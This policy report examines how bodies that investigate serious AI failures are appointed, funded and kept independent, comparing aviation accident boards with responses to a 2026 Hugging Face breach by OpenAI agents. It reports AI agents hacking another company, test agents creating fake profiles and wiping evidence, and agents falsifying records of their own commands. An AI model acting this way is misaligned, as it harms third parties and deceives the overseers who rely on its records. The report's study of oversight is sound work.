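# Independence and Membership of Bodies That Investigate Serious AI Failures

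## What an incident investigation is and what makes one independent

An incident investigation is an inquiry into a failure. In artificial intelligence (AI), that means an event in which a system caused serious harm or came close to causing it. Investigators try to establish what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat. Aviation has investigated failures this way since its first national investigation agency was founded in 1915. AI has no such tradition, and most of the vocabulary for investigating its failures comes from transport and medicine.

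Definitions of "incident" differ on whether to include near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definition, under which an AI incident must have led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is only a "hazard". Air safety law makes a similar distinction but generally requires authorities to investigate both accidents and events that carried a high probability of an accident. Investigators can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, so this report uses "incident" for both.

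*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an imaginary case in which an elderly woman falls in her flat and her care robot raises no alarm. The investigators interview witnesses, extract the robot's data log and establish the facts. Then they test each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would still have happened without it. They find that the robot did not cause the fall. It failed to call for help because it had lost its connection to the sensors in the flat and its own sensors were almost certainly damaged by disinfectant, which a cleaner had been using on it on the housing complex's instructions. The remedies fall to the robot's maker, the makers of the home system and the cleaner. An inquiry confined to the robot company could easily have missed the causes outside it.

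### Learning and blame

An incident investigation starts from something a system did, unlike several similar procedures. A pre-release evaluation tests a model to estimate what it might do once people use it. An audit checks an organisation against a standard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) describes a US bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by government-accredited auditors. A broader risk assessment also doesn't require a failure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

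Criminal and liability inquiries determine who is responsible for a harm. A regulator's enforcement case determines whether a company broke a rule and what penalty should follow. One event can lead to several kinds of investigation at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement, while OpenAI ran its own investigation.

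Accident investigators insist on keeping their work separate from assigning blame. *Annex 13* (2024), a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) sets detailed legal rules for applying this principle. Investigators must identify causes, but naming a cause does not legally imply fault, and the published report must protect the anonymity of the individuals involved. Witness statements may not be used for anything other than safety investigation unless the competent national authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to current and future investigations.

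The no-blame rule exists because people who expect punishment have reason to keep quiet, and the investigator needs what they know. Winfield and colleagues describe the same arrangement inside airlines and hospitals, where safety teams keep what staff tell them away from line managers and disciplinary procedures. They say the purpose is to get staff to talk openly, but they do not measure how much more staff disclose. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, adds that the no-blame rule and the investigators' independence together give investigators the chance to review crucial evidence.

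Safety investigations leave blame to the courts, and the two processes conflict over evidence. In the European Union, an investigator must ask the judicial authority before running a test that might destroy evidence, but may go ahead if they reach no agreement within two weeks. Elsewhere, court proceedings often take priority. The law firm DAC Beachcroft names parallel criminal or judicial proceedings as the most common reason why final air accident reports appear late or never, since some states suspend the safety investigation until the criminal case ends. Separating the two processes also assumes that someone competent is handling the question of blame. Otherwise, the no-blame inquiry may be the only one, and the public may reasonably feel that nobody has answered for the harm.

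### Three ways to staff an investigation

Career investigators handle aviation accidents, usually within an accident board, a standing public agency set up by law to investigate accidents in order to prevent more of them. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board. Its staff are already employed when an accident happens and stay on for the next one, so they develop their methods over time. They often get knowledge of a particular machine from a "party", an organisation involved in the accident that is allowed to supply experts to the official investigation.

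An ad hoc commission is a body that a government or legislature creates to investigate one event and dissolves afterwards. Its appointed members tend to be prominent people with careers elsewhere, such as former politicians, judges, executives and professors, and they hire a temporary staff. Congress created one after the 2008 financial crisis. A commission can draw on people no agency could employ permanently, but it has to build its methods, staff and working relationships from scratch while the evidence ages.

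The organisation's own staff can also investigate, in what engineers call a post-mortem. This is by far the most common form of investigation. According to Winfield and colleagues, airlines and hospitals each run hundreds or thousands of these inquiries a year and finish them in days or weeks, whereas a national body takes months or years. But these inquiries typically don't look beyond the organisation itself. A company may also commission an outside review, in which outsiders investigate on terms they agree with the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came from a combination of the two. OpenAI investigated itself, engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and had two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess how its models had behaved.

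### Six questions about independence

Independence is the freedom of investigators from control by, or reliance on, those whose conduct is under investigation. The reason for wanting it is simple enough. The European Union gives it in the preamble to its regulation: to avoid conflicts of interest and outside interference in determining causes. But the word covers too much to be useful whole. It breaks into six questions:

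1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Where do the members' careers lie?
4. Who sets the scope?
5. Who controls the evidence?
6. Who controls the final text?

How members are appointed matters largely because it affects who can dismiss them. A member whom the investigated organisation can dismiss has a constant reason to be lenient. European states must therefore give air accident investigators a status that guarantees their independence, and give the investigating authority enough money to do its job. Outside government, financial dependence is rarely just a matter of fees. METR took no payment from OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its review of the Hugging Face breach, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Nobody profited from this access,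 but an analysis of that size would have been hard to do without it.

Career ties are harder to see than payments. An investigator may have left the company last year or hope to join it next year. The usual remedy is recusal, a member's withdrawal from a matter because of a tie to it. Organisations can have similar conflicts. METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies. It had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator that certified a faulty aircraft also has its own conduct to defend, so European law counts the regulator's staff among the "persons involved" in an accident and requires investigators to be functionally independent of the regulator.

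An investigation's scope is usually set out in terms of reference, a written statement of what it may examine, over what period and with what powers. A European air accident authority decides the extent of its own investigation, based on the lessons it expects to draw. METR had to agree its scope with OpenAI, and the agreement left out, among other things, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The European investigator-in-charge also has immediate and unrestricted access to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and may call witnesses. Nobody may disturb the site beforehand except for safety or rescue. METR could ask OpenAI for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions, but METR could not collect the data itself.

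An otherwise free inquiry can still lose its findings when the final text is settled. European investigators must invite comments on a draft from the authorities concerned and, through them, from the manufacturer and the operator, but the investigating authority decides what to publish. A redaction right is stronger because it lets the investigated organisation remove material before publication. Such a right can protect legitimate company secrets, but readers should know that it exists and who decides what counts as secret.

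The six answers can differ widely for the same panel, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's AI agent shuts down a hospital's appointment system for two days. A national academy of sciences picks three professors to investigate, and only the academy can remove them. Their universities pay them as usual, and none has worked in the AI industry or wants to. The company, however, has written the terms of reference, which cover the two days of the shutdown but nothing earlier. It also chooses which logs the professors see, and its lawyers may delete passages from the report. The panel is therefore independent in appointment, pay and careers, but not in scope, evidence or text. Its report could be accurate in every line and still omit that an engineer had warned of the fault a month before the shutdown. Journalists would probably call the panel independent, though this would be true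 only of its members.

Public investigators may also lack independence. In March 2026 ICAO amended its standards after accidents involving suspected deliberate interference raised doubts about whether the responsible states could investigate them freely. The new guidance suggests that a state with an actual or perceived conflict of interest may delegate the investigation to another state or invite observers. The amendment, which applies from November 2028, also makes explicit that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay.

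### Impartiality, expertise and balance

Independence concerns a person's ties, while impartiality is a willingness to follow the evidence whatever one thought before. An outside critic, someone with no post in the investigated organisation who criticised it or its field before the incident, may have no ties to the company but have made up their mind years ago. A company engineer may still be scrupulously fair about a colleague's mistake. Rules focus on ties such as contracts and shareholdings because these leave records and states of mind mostly do not.

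Expertise is the ability to understand the system that failed. Balance is a property of the panel as a whole, and means that its members bring a range of disciplines and prior views. A balanced panel might include a past dissenter, someone who warned or objected before the failure while working in or overseeing the organisation or field. Past dissenters bring inside knowledge and sometimes want to be vindicated. A panel drawn from opposing camps may be balanced even if none of its members is impartial.

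Independence conflicts most sharply with expertise, because the people who know a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its day) best usually work, or have worked, for its maker. Governments have trouble competing for these people. In *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*, Whitford (2026) reports that a White House official admitted it is difficult to hire for the federal team that assesses frontier models. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They add that, as far as they know, everyone who examined it had OpenAI's consent.

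Investigators can draw on the knowledge of involved parties without letting them decide the conclusions. Winfield and colleagues propose a robot accident team with an independent leader, two independent technical experts, a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer, who is needed both for advice and for access to the data. The European Union sets more specific limits for regulators, whose representatives may, if they have no conflict of interest, advise the investigator, examine the wreckage, suggest questions and receive documents. They may not help determine causes or draft recommendations. A similar rule could apply to an AI company's engineers, but it would work only if the remaining investigators understood the system well enough to reach a conclusion on their own.

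### What is peculiar to AI failures

The evidence of an AI failure sits on company servers, so a public authority cannot fence it off as it would a crashed aircraft. According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator would want logs of everything that went into and came out of the system, the model's written-out reasoning, records of recent changes, and details of the tools the agent used. Developers hold most of this and have weak incentives to share some of what they find in it. The evidence may also be gone by the time an investigator arrives. In 2025 Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

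The system itself can also become unavailable. To re-run an incident, an investigator needs the same version of the model in the same software environment. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, a sensible precaution that also prevented METR from questioning the model or running experiments on it. This matters because it is unusually hard to tell why an AI system failed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model meant to defy its developer. When researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The model's written reasoning helps, but it does not always match the process that produced the action.

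The length of the records was another problem. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of single agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). No team could read them in the six days METR spent on OpenAI's premises, so METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the misconduct under investigation, and METR could not rule out that its assistants had lied, though it did not notice them doing so. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In roughly 7% of them, the agent had faked part of the record of its own commands, though as far as METR could tell this happened only in small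 experiments.

An investigator of AI can be independent of the company in every ordinary sense and still depend on the company's own model to read the evidence. Using a rival developer's model would remove that dependence, but it would involve a competitor with its own interest, and the investigated company would have to let the rival's model process its confidential transcripts.

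## Deciding who orders the investigation and appoints its members

Whoever orders an incident investigation usually chooses its members, writes its terms of reference and receives its report. Who orders it also determines how much the investigators depend on others' cooperation to get evidence. A company can search its own servers and a prosecutor can demand the data on them, but a panel of professors without legal powers needs the company to share it voluntarily.

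*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists seven inquiries that followed the Hugging Face breach, by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Yet it notes that nearly everything the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. By early November the inquiries had added little to the public account, though official inquiries are slow and some of these may yet produce a great deal.

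### Five possible appointing authorities

The company itself can start an investigation fastest, because it holds the logs, employs the people who understand the system and needs nobody's permission. Companies can also be frank. OpenAI admitted that earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But a company that investigates itself also decides what the investigation covers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an inquiry that focuses on the model's behaviour and pays little attention to managers' decisions risks building the company's defence for it. Readers can check whether the report identifies who approved the test, who saw the alerts and who had the authority to stop it. If it describes the agents in detail but barely mentions the managers, the managers probably set its scope.

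Regulators and state attorneys general can demand documents and punish a refusal, but they investigate whether the company broke the law. They may set aside a failure that broke no rule, even if other developers could learn a lot from it, and a settlement can end the case before anyone publishes an account of the causes.

Government bodies may also have contributed to the failure. Fortune (2026) reported that agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. To its credit, the institute found and disclosed this itself, but it would be the wrong body to appoint a panel on whether the tests had been safe to run. The sign of this conflict of interest is a report that faults the company and the model but omits what the government knew or approved.

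A standing agency that only investigates has not licensed or tested the systems it examines, so it has no earlier decision to defend. It can start work whenever an event meets a legal trigger, so an investigation doesn't depend on a politician's willingness to risk embarrassment. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed such an agency for AI, with an independent board to find the root cause of each significant incident. Politicians would still choose the board and approve its budget. An agency that loses their support can weaken without much public notice, as seats stay empty, reports run late and investigations are never opened.

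Legislatures can compel testimony, and they can question a company and the agencies that oversaw it in the same hearing. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two efforts in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee handles disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach and gave it until 1 October to answer. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, though members of committees that already oversee AI may resist it.

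Legislators also have positions to advance. Hawley's letter called the test and OpenAI's reported failure to act on it "reckless" before the company had answered any questions. He may well be right, but an investigator who announces the verdict in the opening letter gives witnesses a reason to say as little as possible and opponents a reason to dismiss the report. Rival reports from the majority and the minority are another sign of trouble, as is an inquiry that stops when control of the chamber changes. Legislatures are also short of technical staff, and Congress was drawing on the same few people as OpenAI. When Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing on AI dangers, the expected speakers included Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the breach.

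A president or prime minister can appoint a panel within days, order departments to cooperate and give the members access to secrets, but the panel can end just as quickly. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel on major cyberattacks, while they were investigating one. A head of government may also have a stake in the findings, since the government may have used the failed system or cleared it for release. Typical signs of this conflict of interest are a leader who announces the conclusion early and a finished report that is never published.

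### When the user investigates itself: the Minab strike

The organisation that uses an AI system may have as much to hide as the company that built it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The US military then investigated its own strike. It had been using Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

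Within a week of the Iran school strike, Reuters reported that an initial internal investigation had found US forces likely responsible. A further investigation began in March, and its staff interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The newspaper calls this investigation independent, but it also cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike.

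KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry was in its final stages on 19 June. Five days later, President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." On 13 July, more than two dozen senators asked the administration to disclose the findings in unclassified form within a week, along with a plan to prevent a repeat. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

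The public knows the investigators' conclusions only through leaks. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report based on officials involved in the review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since people can rely too heavily on software that works as designed. Without the investigators' report, outsiders cannot tell how much the AI contributed to the strike.

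If the leaks are accurate, the investigators were willing to criticize their own department, even for its staffing cuts. The process failed later, because the Pentagon also controlled publication. An outside body might not have learned more, since much of the evidence is secret and the witnesses serve in the military. But if that body had its own legal duty to report to Congress, the senators would not have had to wait for the Pentagon to release the findings.

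### What the law requires in late 2026

Laws on AI incidents mostly create a duty to report to an authority that something went wrong, rather than a duty to investigate why. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems as a way for companies, users, victims and others to pass information to the institutions that oversee AI products. Reporting does not by itself determine what those institutions do with the information.

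California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to a California Assembly analysis. That office or the attorney general "may transmit" reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The public cannot get the reports through records requests, CalMatters (2025) found, and even legislators may receive them with alleged trade secrets removed.

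The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* also requires the office to send the Legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027. None of this requires anyone to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

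New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a stricter deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. The report needs only a few details, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A company could complete the report before it had any idea of the cause. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office may also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, so a weak federal standard could replace the state's own.

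The Hugging Face breach did not trigger a compulsory independent investigation in either California or Europe. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, gives a different reason for each. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's regime does not require an independent external investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

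The statutes support Kara's account of California. New York's definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, and the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out its four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk that materialises, which in California means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
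- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside an evaluation and in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

Stolen files and credentials fall well short of the first three. The fourth comes closest, but the agents broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation, which the exception for tests may cover. An official could argue that the exception was meant only for tests designed to provoke deception. But if the duty to report that agents hacked another company depends on that argument, the threshold is too high for learning from near misses.

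Kara's account needs a qualification on Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also commit to writing their own root-cause analysis. But the Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself and to appoint independent experts to do so, though it has no duty to use this power after an incident. Constantin reported that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed, so the power may not reach every case.

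At the federal level in the United States, the rules are newer and less binding. In October 2026 the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. A day later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices.

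These practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the developer. They also cover near misses, and they recommend that the developer preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. They give more guidance on how to investigate than either state law does, but they leave the investigation to the developer.

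| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who must investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office | The company, if it signed the code |
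| US federal practices | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody; the practices ask the company to |

If an investigation can't begin until the developer notices a failure, it will often start late. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They complained about the delay, but under these arrangements nobody except Anthropic could have found the cause sooner. Michael's appointment also raises a conflict of interest. The Department of War uses AI itself, and it has yet to release its findings on Minab. A disclosure process that its officials design and run would suit failures at AI companies better than failures in the military's own use of those companies' products.

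### Proposals for an investigating body

In the Guardian, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena called for a better investigation of the Hugging Face breach, one that would not depend on OpenAI's consent. Kara's brief, which makes a similar complaint, recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and extend reporting to what models do during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve, and check afterwards that developers have fixed what failed. The rule on data matters because an investigator can do little with a subpoena once the logs are gone.

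Of the proposals in Congress, a cyber and AI review board sounds most like an investigating body. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on it on 18 November, amid a series of technology outages. The lawmakers also propose safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. To be a strong investigator rather than a discussion group, the board would need the right to open a case without a minister's or company's permission, members whom the departments under review cannot dismiss, and the power to compel evidence.

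The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would create Senator Mark Warner's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would work out how to test models for dangerous capabilities and write best practices for developers. Its duties do not include investigating failures, and no incident would trigger its work. However, the bill contains detailed rules on appointments that the designers of a future investigating board might copy or avoid.

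The secretaries of commerce and the Treasury and the heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA would each select at least one member. The commerce secretary would add experts from outside government, some with ties to AI developers and some without. Members would serve for up to three years, renewable once, and elect their own chair. They would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment ties, and could not take part in deliberations or votes from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit. If a member left early, the chair would nominate a replacement, if possible from the same category, and the board would vote on the nomination.

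Dividing the appointments this way, and letting the board fill its own vacancies, should make it hard for any one official to pack the board. But the commerce secretary would also decide whether each member may see classified information, and any member whose access the secretary restricts must leave the board. The secretary could therefore remove an inconvenient member without formally dismissing them. This may not matter much on a board that writes testing standards, but it would be a serious flaw on one that investigates a failure in which the government had a part.

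The same bill does give NIST a small investigative task. Companies, researchers and others could voluntarily report incidents. NIST's director would decide which incidents to include in a public database and identify their causes, looking at the system, how its operators deployed it and how people used or misused it. The director would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. This would help identify patterns across many incidents, but a director who relies on volunteered information cannot fully investigate a case that a company wants to keep quiet. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), records that the bill was introduced on 21 July and lists no co-sponsors.

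Two other bills followed two days later. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to report incidents and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to slow or shut down a model. Possible triggers include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, a loss of control, or a model's attempts to conceal its abilities or evade shutdown. The secretary would consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, and fines could reach $20 million a day.

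These powers are for stopping a model, and Politico describes no body that would find out why it went wrong. The department would be a poor choice for that job because it would have to defend its own decision to shut the model down or leave it running. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917* (2026), the bill went to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

The second bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four co-sponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the frontier-oversight core of a 269-page discussion draft. The act's full name ends in "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", but neither evaluation nor reporting amounts to investigating a failure.

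California has also focused on assessment. LaCasse reports that Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Both laws are more likely to provide people who could staff an investigation than to start one.

Any of the federal bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, which improves the prospects of the House select committee. A new House caucus on AI safety has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security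 concerns*, calls that number notable given the White House's steadfast opposition to regulating AI. A select committee needs only a House vote, whereas a standing agency needs a law that the president will sign or that Congress can pass over a veto. A select committee is therefore the quickest way to get an investigation with subpoena power, but it is also the most partisan of the available authorities.

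### Objections to a public investigator

A new public body would probably have enough work between disasters. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI that companies or outside researchers have disclosed since the Hugging Face breach, and the body would have more to do if it also investigated near misses. The cost of each case is a stronger objection than a lack of work. To match the $400,000 of free model use that supported METR's review, a public investigator would need a large budget or a legal right to use the developer's computing power. Relying on the developer's computing power would bring back some of the dependence that the new body was meant to end.

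An eighth official inquiry into the breach could be useful even though seven are already open. Prosecutors want to know whether OpenAI broke the law and senators want to know what Congress should do, and neither has to publish a full account of the causes. A lead investigator could also reduce duplication by collecting the technical evidence once and sharing the factual part with the others. But companies will speak less freely to an investigator who passes material to prosecutors. Hoefer observes that a candid report detailing what engineers knew and when is as valuable to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

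Kara suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some protection in exchange for early and honest reports. The hard part is deciding how much protection to give. Lawyers will still tell engineers to write down as little as possible if only the act of reporting is protected, but a company could escape liability by confessing if the protection covers the conduct it reports. A better starting point than either seems to be aviation's compromise, which restricts the use of witness statements but leaves courts free to establish the facts by other means.

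A report might teach attackers how to repeat an incident or reveal a company's methods to its rivals. These risks justify closed hearings and a confidential annex, but not withholding everything. The senators who wrote about Minab asked only for an unclassified version. Who decides what stays secret matters more. If the company or department under investigation decides, a secrecy rule meant for a few technical details can end up hiding the findings.

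No design removes political control altogether, because somebody has to appoint the members. Having several appointing authorities, staggered terms and removal only for misconduct makes interference harder, though the Trump administration has challenged such limits on removal in court. A law that automatically triggers an investigation may do more to prevent interference. If an investigation must follow, say, any unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent into another organisation's systems, an official who wants to avoid one has to break the law openly, rather than simply do nothing as they could if investigations were discretionary.

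The strongest objection is the shortage of experts. An investigator would compete for the same few candidates as the federal team that tests frontier models. A small permanent staff could borrow specialists for each case from universities, testing groups and California's new verification organisations. But many of these specialists will rely on AI companies for access or income, and the law does little to protect them. LawAI points out that SB 53 gives outside evaluators no protection against retaliation for taking part in government investigations. The people best placed to help an investigation know that a developer could cut off a testing group's access after its staff gave evidence.

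## Using career investigators, as accident boards do

Career investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) have for decades investigated accidents involving aircraft, ships, trains and pipelines, and more recently partly self-driving cars. The board's record is relevant to two worries about a similar board for AI. One is that investigators who need help from industry's engineers will end up serving industry, and the other is that a board appointed by the government will go easy on the government.

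### Members who vote and staff who investigate

Five members head the NTSB, each nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for a five-year term. *49 USC 1111*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, allows no more than three from one political party. Only three need technical qualifications, professional standing and demonstrated knowledge of a relevant field, such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or human factors. Members may stay on after their terms until a successor arrives, as the Congressional Research Service (2006) noted, so the board doesn't empty when the Senate is slow to confirm replacements.

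The NTSB's members do little of the investigating. The agency had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and it relies on engineers, chemists, metallurgists and specialists in human performance. A career investigator-in-charge runs each major case. A member may travel to the scene, mainly to act as a spokesperson. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) lists 18 investigation reports that the members adopted themselves that year and 1,418 that staff completed under delegated authority. The members therefore voted on roughly one report in 80, usually about a well-known accident.

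This split protects the facts better than the conclusions. Political appointees decide the probable cause and recommendations in major investigations, but by then the staff have written the factual record, which the NTSB normally publishes. A member who wanted to shield a company or department from blame would have to argue against public evidence.

Congress put the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out in 1974. An accident might expose failings in the department's own rules, so Congress wanted an investigator that was "totally separate and independent" of every other agency. The NTSB can only make recommendations; it cannot regulate transport or punish anyone who ignores it. It reports that recipients have carried out the recommended action in 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. An AI board might see fewer of its recommendations carried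 out, because many NTSB recommendations go to a regulator that can turn them into binding rules, and no federal agency yet regulates AI developers the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines.

OpenJurist's *49 USC 1112* also lets the NTSB bring in outsiders for a single case, by setting up a special board of inquiry when an air accident raises a substantial question of public safety. One NTSB member chairs the board, and the president appoints two members of the public who have suitable training and experience and no financial interest in an aviation enterprise involved in the accident. An AI board could similarly bring in a specialist in model training whom it could not afford to employ full time. It would be better for someone other than the president to choose the outside members.

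### How the international and European rules differ

ICAO's Annex 13 and the European Union's Regulation 996/2010 both require an independent investigating authority, but the European rules are harder to evade. Annex 13 requires each state's authority to be independent of aviation regulators and anyone else who could interfere, and to have unrestricted control over the investigation. ICAO has no court to enforce this, and a state that does not comply can notify ICAO of the difference. The European regulation binds member states directly, and the European Commission can take a government to court for breaking it. It also forbids investigators to seek or accept instructions from anybody. The head of the authority must have experience and competence in civil aviation safety, whereas US law requires expertise of only three of the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board.

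Both sets of rules let manufacturers take part in investigations through their governments. The countries where an aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated may each send an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. The representative is usually a professional investigator, so the company's engineers are supervised by both the representative and the investigating authority. If the authority rejects a country's comments on the draft, the country can have the comments attached to the published report so that readers can judge the disagreement.

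A similar arrangement would suit AI, because a few countries build most of the leading models and nearly every country uses them. If an American model shut down a hospital in Portugal, Portuguese investigators could lead the inquiry while an American representative brought in the developer's engineers. At present, the Portuguese investigators would probably have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

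Neither text gives individual investigators much security of tenure. The European regulation guarantees their independence but leaves each state to decide what that means in practice. Annex 13 deals mainly with the authority as an institution, so a government could comply with most of its wording and still replace the people in charge.

### The party system, step by step

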